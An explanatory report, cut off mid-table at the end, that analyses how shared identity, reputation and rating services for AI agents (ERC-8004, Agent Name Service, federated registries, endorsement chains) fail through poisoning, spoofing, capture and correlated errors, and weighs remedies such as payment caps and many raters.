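# How shared trust services for AI agents fail, and what redundancy they need

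## What a shared trust service is and how its errors spread

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as calling other software, ordering goods or paying bills. In doing so, it deals with agents and tools that strangers run. An agent can ask a trust service, an outside service that some writers call a trust oracle, whether one of these parties is genuine, reliable or safe. The agent that asks and acts on the answer is the relying agent, and the agent, tool or business it asks about is the rated party.

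Agents on open networks need outside help to decide whom to trust. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents with different owners may share no identity provider, audit mechanism or reputation system. An agent's own description of itself is not enough to establish trust. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent posts an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills and network address. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes these cards as self-claims that somebody else must vouch for, and *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) notes that a reliable agent and one that confidently overstates its abilities publish the same advertisement.

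### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a small manufacturer's purchasing agent needs a batch of valves and finds the agent of a supplier it has never dealt with. It sends the supplier's identifier to a trust service and gets back a score of 93 out of 100. Its instructions are to buy from any supplier that scores 90 or more, so it pays $500.

HKU SPACE's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a case study by staff of Amazon and the start-up t54, describes a check of this kind that is already in use. Before an agent pays, t54's software examines the payment address's blockchain history and the seller's web page, social media presence and server health, then combines the results into a risk score. If the score misses the threshold, ordinary program code blocks the payment, and the language model cannot override it. t54 reports more than 20 million transactions,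 none of which a human approved. At $0.001 to $0.01 each, they total only about $20,000 to $200,000.

The valve purchase can go wrong in five places. The first is the data, because the records behind the 93 can be faked cheaply. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined agents listed under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and reviewing agents on Ethereum and related blockchains. A single feedback record was enough to fabricate a reputation, and it cost $0.0027 on the Base chain and $0.055 on Ethereum itself. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that one record with the top value was enough to lift the median rated agent above a threshold of 90 on every chain measured.

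A bad formula can distort a trust score even when the data are honest. The standard's built-in summary function returns a plain mean. If no rule fixes the rating scale, and nine reviewers enter 40 while a tenth enters 1,000, the mean is 136 but the median is 40. A median alone does not prevent repeated reviews from skewing the score. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found one reviewer with 1,181 feedback records about a single agent, and recommends capping each reviewer's weight as well.

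A trust service's operator may also make a mistake, sell out, suffer a break-in or leave. AgentKarma (2026), a small service that scored agents' payment wallets, offered sample code that paid a seller whenever its trust score was high. The project has since shut down its live database, so any agent still running that code can no longer look up scores there. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) describes a draft protocol in which a shop looks up the buyer's agent instead. The draft acknowledges that whoever breaches the scoring authority can forge scores, and proposes that the authority sign its answers. A signature guards against tampering in transit, but it helps much less against an intruder inside the authority, who can probably get the false scores signed too.

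The network path is a separate weak point, because the purchasing agent must first reach the real service. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who registers a tool as "mcp-github" to catch agents looking for "github-mcp". The same trick would work for a trust service and would gain the attacker more, because a false trust service can vouch for any number of accomplices.

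The agent's own rule comes last. A rule such as "pay if the score is at least 90" can be reckless even when the score is sound, because it applies the same threshold to a $500 order and a $500,000 order.

Four terms cover most of what can go wrong with the service itself. Capture means that the service comes to serve those it rates, its owner or a government instead of the agents that rely on it. Poisoning means that someone feeds the service false data, so that it gives wrong answers while working as designed. A spoofed endpoint is a network address that passes for the service but that someone else runs. Correlated failure means that failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Capture, poisoning, spoofing or an honest mistake can each cause it once enough agents depend on one source.

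### Identity, conduct and tests

Trust services answer three questions about an agent: who it is, how it has behaved, and whether it has passed a test. It is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

Registries, which are directories that list agents or tools with their names, addresses and keys, deal mainly with identity. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs, from a central list to a distributed index, and examines how a user of each can verify that an agent is who it claims to be. Verifying an agent's identity does not show how it behaves. Website certificates have the same limit. The CA/Browser Forum's *Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) set the rules for certificates that name the legal entity behind a website and are issued after extra checks. The guidelines state that these certificates "focus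 only on the identity of the Subject" and disclaim any assurance that the subject is honest, obeys the law or is safe to do business with, so a fraudster with a properly registered company can pass the checks.

A reputation score is a number computed from reports of an agent's past dealings. It describes conduct, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a record of conduct requires persistent identity, because otherwise an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Even an accurate record doesn't guarantee future behaviour. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) explains that an agent with a good reputation can keep earning honest income from it or exploit it by cheating. If the valve supplier expects $5,000 in future profit from staying honest and holds $8,000 in prepaid orders, disappearing with the money pays better, provided it can start again elsewhere. A widely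 shared score makes this worse in one respect, because it can bring in the prepaid orders all at once.

A safety rating is a verdict based on an assessor's tests or scans. Hlido, a service that reviews AI agents, scans tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and sorts them into four tiers from "safe" to "dangerous". Hlido says the tier measures how much damage a hijacked server could do, not whether its maintainer is trustworthy. Hlido also sells a general trust score from 0 to 100, verdicts on individual marketing claims and a register of past incidents. An agent that treats the scan result as evidence of the maintainer's trustworthiness makes a serious mistake, even if the scan is correct.

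### Domain names, certificates and credit ratings

Older systems have done similar jobs for decades, and much of the evidence about trust services comes from them.

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. It is a hierarchy. Root servers point to the servers for .com, and those point to the servers that the owner of example.com has chosen. Most devices leave the search to a resolver, a server run by an internet provider or a large technology company. The resolver stores each answer for a period set by the domain's owner. An error high in the hierarchy can therefore affect every name below it, and resolvers can keep giving a wrong answer after it has been corrected, until their stored copies expire.

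DNS supplies an address but does not prove who answers there. To prove that, a website presents a certificate, which is a signed statement binding a cryptographic key to a domain name. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust for this purpose. The browser checks that the signature leads back to an authority in its root store, the list of authorities it accepts, that the name matches, and that the certificate is within its validity dates. Revocation means withdrawing a certificate before it expires. Authorities also enter certificates in transparency logs, public records that anyone can add to but nobody can secretly alter, so that a domain's owner can spot a certificate it never requested. The logs matter because an authority in the root store can usually vouch for any domain.

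Credit rating agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Investors' mandates and regulators' rules often refer to these ratings, so a single downgrade can push many holders to sell the same bond at once.

The new agent registries depend partly on older systems, namely DNS and certificate authorities. According to Singh and colleagues, a publisher who wants to use a company's name in the MCP Registry must prove control of that company's domain through a DNS record, and agents that use A2A verify each other's servers through certificates. They also argue that these systems were never designed for huge numbers of fast-changing agents, and that revocation in particular is too slow.

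### What sharing does to the numbers

Suppose 10,000 purchasing agents each face a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer about their supplier. If the errors are independent, wrong answers will mislead about 100 agents, with a standard deviation of about 10. If all 10,000 agents instead rely on one answer with the same 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 99% chance that it misleads none of them and a 1% chance that it misleads them all.

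| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents misled | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | about 10 | about 995 |
| Chance that more than 150 go wrong | about 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Average number misled in the worst 1% of cases | fewer than 130 | 10,000 |

At $500 an order, the average loss is $50,000 whether errors are independent or shared. A reserve of $75,000 would almost never run out if errors were independent, but the shared error would cost $5 million. It would also overwhelm a repair staff that can correct 150 bad orders, because it produces 10,000.

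Real cases fall between the columns, and even a little sharing matters. With *n* agents, an error chance *p* and a correlation *ρ* between any two agents' errors, the variance of the number misled is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. For 10,000 agents and *p* = 0.01, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 100. As *n* grows, the standard deviation of the fraction misled approaches the square root of *ρp*(1 − *p*), about one percentage point in this example, rather than zero.

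*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a general version of this for agents that run on the same AI model. As the fleet grows, the independent part of the risk averages out, but the common shock does not. The paper's numbers are illustrative and its shared component is a model, but the argument applies to a shared rating with little change.

One well-funded shared service may be much more accurate than 10,000 agents guessing separately, and its operator can correct an error for everyone at once. If the service is wrong 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the average number of agents misled falls from 100 to 10. In the worst case, though, all 10,000 are still misled. The worst case deserves more weight if the victims could not recover from it.

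Two incidents from older services show what a shared error looks like. For 55 minutes one morning in January 2009, Google marked nearly all its search results as potentially harmful. According to *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (Gaither, 2009), an employee updating the list of dangerous sites had mistakenly added the entry "/", which matches every web address. The second incident involved Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and computes a bot score for them, a rating of whether a visitor is a program. In November 2025, a database change doubled the size of a file used for that score (Cloudflare, 2025). The software on Cloudflare's newer servers crashed, and visitors got error pages. The older servers gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people, while sites that ignored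 the score were unaffected. The main disruption lasted about three hours, partly because good and bad versions of the file alternated at first and the engineers suspected an attack.

Both errors were obvious, and both made something look less trustworthy than it was. The opposite error, such as a score of 93 for a dishonest supplier, would be more dangerous for the purchasing agent because the order would look normal until the valves failed to arrive. Neither incident shows how long such an error would go unnoticed.

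Nobody can yet quantify *ρ* for agents' trust services. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists what an insurer would need to know, including the share of agents that depend on the same tools and data sources, and reports that nobody tracks this share systematically. In the meantime, insurers protect themselves with exclusions and with policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Many developers keep a second AI model provider on standby, which reduces the effect of outages, but a standby that takes over only when the first source stops responding does not protect against wrong answers from that source.

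### Three views of the remedy

One approach is a common identity system that gives every agent a name anyone can check in the same way, such as the proposed Agent Name Service, which is modelled on DNS. A second is to have many registries and competing raters that work from open records, which is roughly the idea of ERC-8004. A third is to rely less on ratings and set exposure limits, which cap what an agent can lose if a rating is wrong. *AgentValve* argues for payment caps because a reputation score alone does not limit how much money is at risk. Sharif's draft combines scores with caps, allowing $10 per payment at the second-lowest level and $50,000 at the highest, so a forged top score can still lead to a large loss.

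The case for many raters depends on whether ratings can be made too costly to falsify, whether competition stops raters from serving the businesses they rate, and whether the services fail independently. Independent failure is doubtful if they use the same records and the same AI models. Supporters of caps also worry that even an accurate rating may do harm when thousands of agents act on it in the same minute. For a common identity system, the hardest questions are whether an agent should proceed when the service does not respond, how the agent can know it has reached the real service, and whether anyone can drop a failed service that everybody depends on.

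## The case for one common identity system

Much of the case for a common identity system rests on predictions about what will happen without one. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) predicts that under a patchwork of proprietary protocols "the agent economy will grow inside private silos", where each company's agents work best with its preferred merchants and payment providers. Sine also expects more fraud, because an agent would have no reliable way to tell an airline's booking system from a convincing imitation.

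Sine is chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which sells domain names and would gain if every agent needed one, but the argument is reasonable. If five platforms each kept their own directory of agents, the valve supplier would have to claim its name in all five to keep a fraudster from taking it in one. A domain name has one owner at a time, and everyone who looks it up should reach that owner's servers. Sine gives no figures on fraud, though, and a closed platform can prevent some of it by vetting its members.

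The main proposal of this kind is Agent Name Service (ANS). *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Narajala, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first outlined it as a directory for agents that use different protocols. GoDaddy helped develop it, and on 10 November 2026 it became a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, with support from 11 organisations. The foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, argues that agents "can't succeed without verifiable identity" and that neutral governance will let the whole industry share one basis for it. GoDaddy considered inventing a new global namespace but chose DNS because it already has resolvers that answer billions of queries a day, a standard way to prove ownership, and tools that engineers know.

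### Why names need one root

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design, made the classic argument for a single naming system in RFC 2826 (2000). A name is useful for communication only if it means the same thing to the person who shares it and the person who receives it. With two competing sets of root servers, the same name could lead to different computers, depending on which set a user's resolver consulted. Private networks can use their own names, but public names have to come from one hierarchy with one root.

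The argument also applies to agents. If the valve supplier's agent recommends a shipping agent by name, the purchasing agent needs to reach the same shipper. But RFC 2826 is about names, and it does not establish that one organisation should vouch for everyone who holds a name. ANS uses the single DNS root for names but lets several organisations register agents.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a single root to trust. In this design, from researchers at the China Internet Network Information Center, Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one "Agent Root" keeps the list of trusted registries and announces when a registry has turned malicious. An agent at abc.com would get a longer name under its registry, such as abc.com.atiagent.cn. The root could cut off a bad registry for everyone at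 once, but a mistaken or politically motivated decision would spread just as fast.

### How ANS works

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an April 2026 draft by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, sets out the procedure. Suppose the valve supplier wants to register its ordering agent at orders.valves.example.

1. The supplier applies to a registration authority, the organisation that admits agents to the system. It submits the domain name, a version number, at least one network address and a request for a certificate.
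2. The registration authority tests whether the supplier controls the domain. It asks the supplier to place a particular value in the domain's DNS records or on its web server, as certificate authorities already do for websites.
3. The supplier obtains two certificates. A public certificate authority signs an ordinary one for the domain. A private authority signs an identity certificate for the agent's full name, ans://v1.0.0.orders.valves.example, which includes the version. Industry rules forbid public authorities to put names of that kind in website certificates.
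4. The registration authority enters the registration in a transparency log. Any later change to the agent's software requires a new version number, a new identity certificate and a new entry.
5. The supplier publishes DNS records that the registration authority has drawn up. These show where to find the agent and which protocol it uses, link to its log entry, and give a fingerprint of its ordinary certificate.
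6. Monitoring programs compare the live DNS records and the agent's published description with the log. They can report a mismatch but cannot remove an agent. The registration authority needs reports from more than one monitor, and must confirm the problem itself, before it tells directories to drop the agent.

When the purchasing agent connects, the two agents exchange certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. The purchasing agent then chooses whether to check more. It can stop at the ordinary certificate check, which the draft calls Bronze. Silver adds a comparison of the certificate with the fingerprint in DNS, and Gold adds a check of the log entry to both. The supplier's agent can supply a signed receipt from the log, so even a Gold check may need no live query. This makes ANS less exposed to outages than a service that every agent must query before every purchase.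 If the registration authority goes down, agents that have already registered can keep verifying each other until their certificates expire.

Courtney and colleagues open with a fraud that ANS only partly prevents. A payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier, and a fraudster has set up a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. Under ANS's minimum requirements, the fraudster could register the look-alike there too, because the fraudster controls it. Optional evidence, such as a certificate that names the legal company or a Legal Entity Identifier (a standard code for organisations), could expose the fraud. The log would also make the fake registration public. Without the optional evidence, the payment agent must already know the supplier's real domain.

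### Who runs it, and how finished it is

In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans for ANS and promised a system that would not rely on "proprietary registries or centralized control". The April draft allows any organisation to run a registration authority or a log, but it describes a first phase with a single registration authority and leaves a federation of many to future work.

GoDaddy already runs *Discover Verified AI Agents*, a service with a searchable registry of agents and a public log on its site. According to the Linux news site It's FOSS, the company had ANS running months before the Linux Foundation became involved. GoDaddy reused the certificate service that handles its more than 100 million active website certificates. It is unclear whether anyone else runs a public registration authority yet.

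This concentration weakens the Gold check, which should combine evidence from three separate sources. A supplier could buy its domain, DNS hosting and ordinary certificate from GoDaddy and also register its agent there, with the registration recorded in GoDaddy's own log. A serious break-in at GoDaddy might then compromise all three sources. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that someone who compromised an organisation running both the registration authority and the log could forge entries. They propose regularly publishing fingerprints of the log on an independent ledger, which would stop the operator from rewriting old entries but probably not from adding a false new one.

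The specification is also unfinished. The Linux Foundation describes it as "now formalized" in seven documents, but Agent Name Service's own website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, calls them "drafts under active development". These documents are newer than the April draft and differ from it in places. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a news summary written by AI agents, reports that the identity certificate has become optional. The DNS fingerprint and DNSSEC, the system of signatures that protects DNS records from forgery, are optional too. The project has postponed the link to Legal Entity Identifiers, which removes one defence against look-alike domains for now.

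### Does an agent's data fit in DNS?

DNS works fastest with short answers, so its supporters need to show that an agent's details will fit. Seethiraju, Thakar and two colleagues at Verisign, which runs the .com registry, tested this in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026).

Data on live agents are scarce, so they used two substitutes. They measured the length of 119,757 unique service addresses, then searched the source code of 62,739 listed MCP servers for the names of the tools each server offers. Only 13,607 of the servers, or 22%, had tool names that the search could detect. From these figures they estimated the size of a response that would be large enough for most agents:

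| Part of the response | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Network address | 108 |
| Tool names | 494 |
| Protocol name | 7 |
| DNSSEC signature | 296 |
| Certificate fingerprint | 35 |
| Other DNS fields | 86 |
| Total | 1,026 |

The recommended maximum response size is 1,232 bytes. Networks may split a larger response, or the resolver may have to repeat the query over a slower type of connection. The estimated response uses 83% of the limit. If its other parts stay the same size, it has room for 700 bytes of tool names. At least 95% of the servers with detectable tools needed no more than 572 bytes, but the largest 1% needed 1,918 or more. The tool names of between 1% and 5% of these servers would therefore not fit, and those servers could use the slower connection.

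The result is better evidence for DNS than for ANS. Seethiraju and colleagues point out that ANS spreads an agent's details over several DNS records and needs another lookup at a registry. In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched DNS-AID, a sister project for finding agents, which also needs several lookups. The study measured only size and left the number of lookups and their speed to later work. It also has no bearing on the claim about fraud, because a dishonest agent's details would fit just as well.

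### A directory run by one company

A business can also buy a common identity system for its own agents. One example is Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a directory that Microsoft runs as an online service. Singh and colleagues say it combines an agent's identity with the customer's rules on what the agent may access and under what conditions.

This arrangement has a practical advantage over ANS because it keeps identity and permission in one place. An administrator can withdraw a misbehaving agent's access without waiting for strangers to read a log. But the manufacturer's directory doesn't include the valve supplier, and its administrators have no authority over the supplier's agent. If every large software company sold such a directory and the directories did not recognise each other's agents, they would create the silos Sine warns about. Courtney and colleagues offer a compromise in which a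 company runs a private copy of ANS for its own agents, or shares one with its partners, using the same protocol as the public system.

### Is revocation fast enough?

*Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) makes the main technical objection, that DNS and certificates change too slowly for agents. An agent may give some of its authority to a helper it has just created, and must be able to withdraw that authority at once if the helper misbehaves. A certificate's revocation can take minutes to spread, and some internet providers keep old DNS records for 24 to 48 hours. If trillions of agents held certificates, the lists of revoked ones would also become unmanageably long. Raskar and colleagues belong to Project NANDA, which is developing its own index of agents. Singh and colleagues raise a similar objection, but it isn't independent, because five of them also co-wrote *Upgrade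 or Switch*.

One reply is that engineers can extend the existing protocols, and *Upgrade or Switch* itself explains how. DNS servers could push changes to resolvers worldwide, with a target of under one second, instead of waiting for stored copies to expire. A server could also send proof with each connection that its certificate is still valid, and each proof would expire after a minute. Raskar and colleagues estimate that an upgrade would take 12 to 18 months and an entirely new system three to five years.

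They also concede that nobody has measured how fast agents need these checks to be. The April draft of ANS requires revocation lists to show a revoked identity certificate within five minutes. Le Fil IA reports that under the newer documents, an agent that checks offline may accept a revoked registration for up to 2 hours and 10 minutes. Suppose 10,000 purchasing agents each place one $500 order a day with the valve supplier, at random times, and thieves take over the supplier's domain. The thieves would collect about 35 orders worth $17,000 in five minutes, and about 900 orders worth $450,000 in 2 hours and 10 minutes.

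But somebody has to notice the theft first, and the April draft gives monitors up to 24 hours to detect a changed DNS record. In that time the thieves could collect 10,000 orders, worth $5 million. For purchases like these, faster detection would save far more than cutting revocation time from minutes to milliseconds.

The objection is stronger for short-lived helpers. Under the April draft, a registration authority should handle 1,000 registrations an hour, which is far too few if agents create thousands of helpers a minute. A design modelled on DNS can be faster, as Zhang and colleagues' prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations a second. A company could also register only the main agent and control its helpers privately. But Le Fil IA reports that the current ANS documents do not cover delegation, so each company would have to devise its own method.

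### What ANS does not rate

Like a website certificate, an ANS registration covers only identity, because Courtney and colleagues limit the registration authority to the question "Who are you?" The log shows which version of the software the owner declared, but not which version is running. They list ways to check the running software as future work.

Sine claims more for ANS, including that agents could confirm what other agents "are authorized to do", but the project's website leaves that decision to applications. Sine also gives the example of a supplier that buys a procurement agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. ANS could easily miss this. If the supplier bought the whole company behind the agent, the same legal entity would still control the same domain. If nudging the agent involved changing its software, ANS would depend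 on the new owner to declare the change.

Courtney and colleagues leave judgements of quality to other organisations. Auditors can vouch for an agent's security practices, and competing "Trust Index" providers can score agents by combining the log with records of transactions and disputes. An agent keeps its domain name when its version changes, so these raters could follow its record for years. But they would all depend on the same identity records, so a false registration could mislead them all.

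## The case for many registries and raters

When there is only one trust service, its operator decides who can do business with agents. If the operator removes the valve supplier from the list, whether by mistake, under government pressure or because a rival paid for it, every purchasing agent stops ordering at once and the supplier has nowhere else to apply. With many services, a supplier that one registry rejects can join another, and an agent that distrusts one rater can ask a different one.

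In *ERC-8004*, a discussion thread among Ethereum developers, one contributor asked who would run a single registry, set its registration fee, stop impostors from claiming other companies' domains and approve changes to the software. The contributor called a single registry "a single point of failure" and preferred separate ones for finance, games or a particular company, each with its own fees. Some could follow a particular country's regulations.

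Relying agents also have different needs. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed matching security to the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. Even when buying the same valve, a farm may care most about price and delivery, and a chemical plant about how the valve behaves under pressure. A single score of 93 combines these qualities using the same weights for every buyer.

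This argument is stronger for raters than for registries. Two raters can give the supplier different scores without either being wrong, but, as the Internet Architecture Board argued, a name has to mean the same thing to everyone. Most designs with many registries therefore take their names from a shared system.

### ERC-8004: one ledger, many scorers

ERC-8004 keeps everyone's records in one place and leaves the scoring to whoever reads them. The records are stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The standard has three registries, and each blockchain it runs on has one copy of each. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later.

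The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that its owner can sell. The token points to a registration file, usually stored elsewhere, with the agent's name, description and network addresses. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, a website for browsing the registries, notes that selling an agent does not reset its reputation. A fraudster could therefore buy a well-reviewed identity instead of earning the reviews.

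The Reputation Registry holds feedback. Each record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's blockchain address, a value and up to two tags that name what the value measures. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives the example of 99.77% uptime, which a reviewer would enter as 9977 with two decimal places and the tag "uptime". The reviewer can add a link to a file with further evidence, such as proof of payment. Reviewers can withdraw a record, but it stays visible, and anyone can attach a reply to it.

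An older revision on Ethereum's standards site required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. The deployed version accepts feedback from any address except those of the agent's owner and operators. This stops an agent from blocking its critics, but it also allows feedback from those who have never dealt with the agent.

The contract, the program that runs the registry, stores no official score. It can calculate a mean, but the caller has to list the reviewers to include and can restrict the calculation to ratings with particular tags. Suppose two farms have rated the valve supplier's quality at 98 and 94, a chemical plant has rated it at 60, and an unknown address has given it 100. An agent that counts only the farms gets 96, one that counts only the chemical plant gets 60, and one that counts all four gets 88. All three means are correct, but if each agent has a threshold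 of 90, only the first buys.

Ethernal, a blockchain software company, calls this the registry's "most consequential design choice". De Rossi and colleagues expected specialised scorers, auditors and insurers to emerge and use the records. One company could monitor uptime while another tracked trading profits, and a relying agent could choose a source it trusted for each. Because the records are public, a new scorer can start with the same history as an established one. That should make a bad scorer easier to leave than if it owned the reviews.

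The relying agent still has to decide which reviewers to believe. The standard's designers expected other services to rate the reviewers, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that these services did not yet exist. Choosing a tag does not always help, because reviewers use the same tag differently. Among 19 Ethereum records with the tag "review", the median value was 4 but the highest was 100, apparently because some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100.

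The Validation Registry is meant for riskier work. An agent's owner asks a named validator to check a job, and the validator records a verdict. The validator might run the job again with its own money at stake, verify a cryptographic proof, or rely on secure hardware that attests to which program ran. Since the owner of the rated agent picks the validator, any agent relying on the verdict has to judge the validator too. This registry was not yet in real use in spring 2026. Quicknode (2026) listed it only on test networks in April, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no confirmed deployment on a main network by 13 May. ERC-8004 therefore had customer reviews for low-risk jobs such as ordering a pizza, but not yet the stronger checks meant for high-risk jobs such as medical diagnosis.

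### Registrations and working agents

By 13 May 2026, the registries on the three blockchains listed 173,473 agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined how many of them offered anything:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that declares at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
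| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Only about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, had a valid file and a declared service. The number of working agents could be lower, since a declared service may not respond, or somewhat higher, since the count leaves out agents whose files don't follow the standard's format.

Mass registration explains part of the gap. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half of its total, and the top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of all agents. Some concentration is harmless. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

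Independent opinions are also scarce. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 records, an average of 387 each, and on all three blockchains many reviewers appear to be working together. Agents registered on more than one blockchain showed no significant correlation between their scores on each, so evidently reputation can be siloed on open ledgers too.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which found that the richer evidence about agents was concentrated in a small subset of them. Some evidence suggests that the scores carry information. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that, up to 9 June 2026, adjusted reputations on Ethereum tended to be better for more active agents. This is weak support, because a dishonest owner can fake activity as well as reviews.

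Registrations have grown quickly since then. In October 2026, ASPERN, a small analytics site, counted 941,317, of which 203,619 (22%) had a readable description. It also tried to contact 2,579 computers that host agents, and 683 answered. The rise from 7% to 22% is not evidence that a larger share of agents work, because ASPERN's figures may cover more blockchains than the May study, and a readable description is an easier test than a valid file with a declared service.

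### Registries that refer to one another

ERC-8004 allows many scorers but keeps the records on each blockchain together. Federation is a looser arrangement in which separate organisations keep their own registries and agree on how to search across them.

*ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes such a method, called Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD). The valve supplier would publish a description of its agent once, on its own domain. Competing search services would collect these descriptions, much as search engines collect web pages, and index the parts they understood. The purchasing agent would send a search service a request for industrial valves instead of reading thousands of descriptions itself. In ARD's referrals mode, one search service can point to another. ARD was still a proposal in August 2026, at version 0.91.

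The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service adds a way to check copies. Singh and colleagues explain that it names each record by its digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the record's contents. An index spread over many computers matches a skill, such as valve supply, to the digests of suitable records, and then each digest to the registries that hold a copy. The purchasing agent downloads the record from any of these registries and recalculates the digest. If the registry has changed even one character, the digests will not match. The agent therefore doesn't need to trust the registry that supplied the copy, and it can use another if one is down.

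A matching digest proves only that the copy is exact. If the supplier lied in its record, every registry will hold the same false information. An outdated record also passes the check because it still matches its own digest, so the agent needs another way to learn which version is current. AGNTCY uses the signing system Sigstore to show who published a record. Singh and colleagues concede that Sigstore depends on a partly centralised root of trust, and suggest also recording the signatures on a blockchain, for instance through ERC-8004.

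The NANDA index also links separate registries. It relies on documents called AgentFacts, in which issuers can sign claims about what an agent can do. A purchasing agent could accept a testing laboratory's claim about a supplier's agent and ignore the supplier's own, whichever registry it used to find the agent. Rodriguez (2026) objects in *Agent Identity URI Scheme* that NANDA does not specify a format for agents' names, which matters if several registries are to recognise the same agent.

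The MCP Registry keeps a central list of tool servers that is copied in many places. Publishers log in through GitHub, a site for sharing software, and submit descriptions of their servers. According to Singh and colleagues, a small number of client applications regularly fetch the list, either from the registry or from private mirrors, and save it. Users' requests go to the saved copy, so users can still find the tools already listed if the central registry goes down. A company can also run a mirror that lists only tools it has approved.

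Copying delays corrections, though. If a mirror updates once an hour and a client updates from the mirror once a day, a malicious server could stay in the client for up to 25 hours after the registry removes it. A bad entry also spreads to every mirror that does not filter it out. The registry stores only descriptions. The programs are stored in package collections such as npm and PyPI, so the safety of the code depends on those collections.

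### Chains of endorsement and chosen roots

A relying agent could also start from a party it already trusts. *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025), under review as an Ethereum standard, proposes a registry of endorsements between agents. Suppose the manufacturer chooses its trade association as gatekeeper. The association has endorsed a testing laboratory, which has endorsed the valve supplier. The registry checks that every endorsement on this path meets a minimum level, either "marginal" or "full", and that the gatekeeper has not denied anyone on the path.

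ERC-8107 treats withdrawing an endorsement differently from denying an agent. If the laboratory withdraws its endorsement, the supplier can still qualify through another one. If the trade association denies the supplier, no other endorsement can override that denial for manufacturers that use the association as their gatekeeper, but manufacturers with other gatekeepers can keep buying. An unfair or mistaken ban therefore affects only the agents that chose to rely on the party that issued it.

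A chain of endorsements is only as reliable as its least careful member, and accepting longer chains quickly increases the number of parties a manufacturer relies on. If each party endorses ten others and the manufacturer accepts paths of three endorsements, up to 1,000 agents can qualify at the end of a path, and any of the 110 parties in between can let in a fraudster. OpenPGP, the encryption standard that inspired this design, can require several weaker endorsements of a key before accepting it. ERC-8107 checks one path at a time, so a cautious manufacturer would have to demand a second, separate path itself.

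The endorsements are also attached to names in the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), such as alice.eth. If the laboratory lets its name lapse and a stranger registers it, the stranger inherits the trade association's endorsement and can immediately vouch for others. Bryan recommends that endorsements for high-stakes work expire within 90 days, and that agents relying on them check whether the name has been re-registered.

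Rodriguez avoids chains by putting the endorser in the agent's name. A name such as agent://acme.com/workflow/approval, followed by a unique code, means that acme.com, which Rodriguez calls the trust root, vouches for the agent and for its ability to handle approvals. An agent searching under several roots has to query each one separately, and trust in one root does not extend to the others. The root signs a statement of what the agent may do, which other agents can check with a saved copy of the root's public key, even when the root is offline.

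How far a name can be trusted here depends mostly on the choice of root. If the root is the valve supplier's own domain, the name is just another claim the supplier makes about itself, so the purchasing agent would do better to search under the supplier's trade association. But an agent that moves to a different root gets a new identity, so a supplier leaving a corrupt association would lose its name and perhaps the reputation attached to it. Rodriguez simulated 10,000 registrations and found that searches returned the right agents, but the simulation did not test whether roots would vouch honestly.

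### Which layers stay shared

Each of these designs offers a choice at one layer and relies on something common at another:

| Design | Where there can be many | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Scorers and sets of reviewers | The blockchain and its one set of registries |
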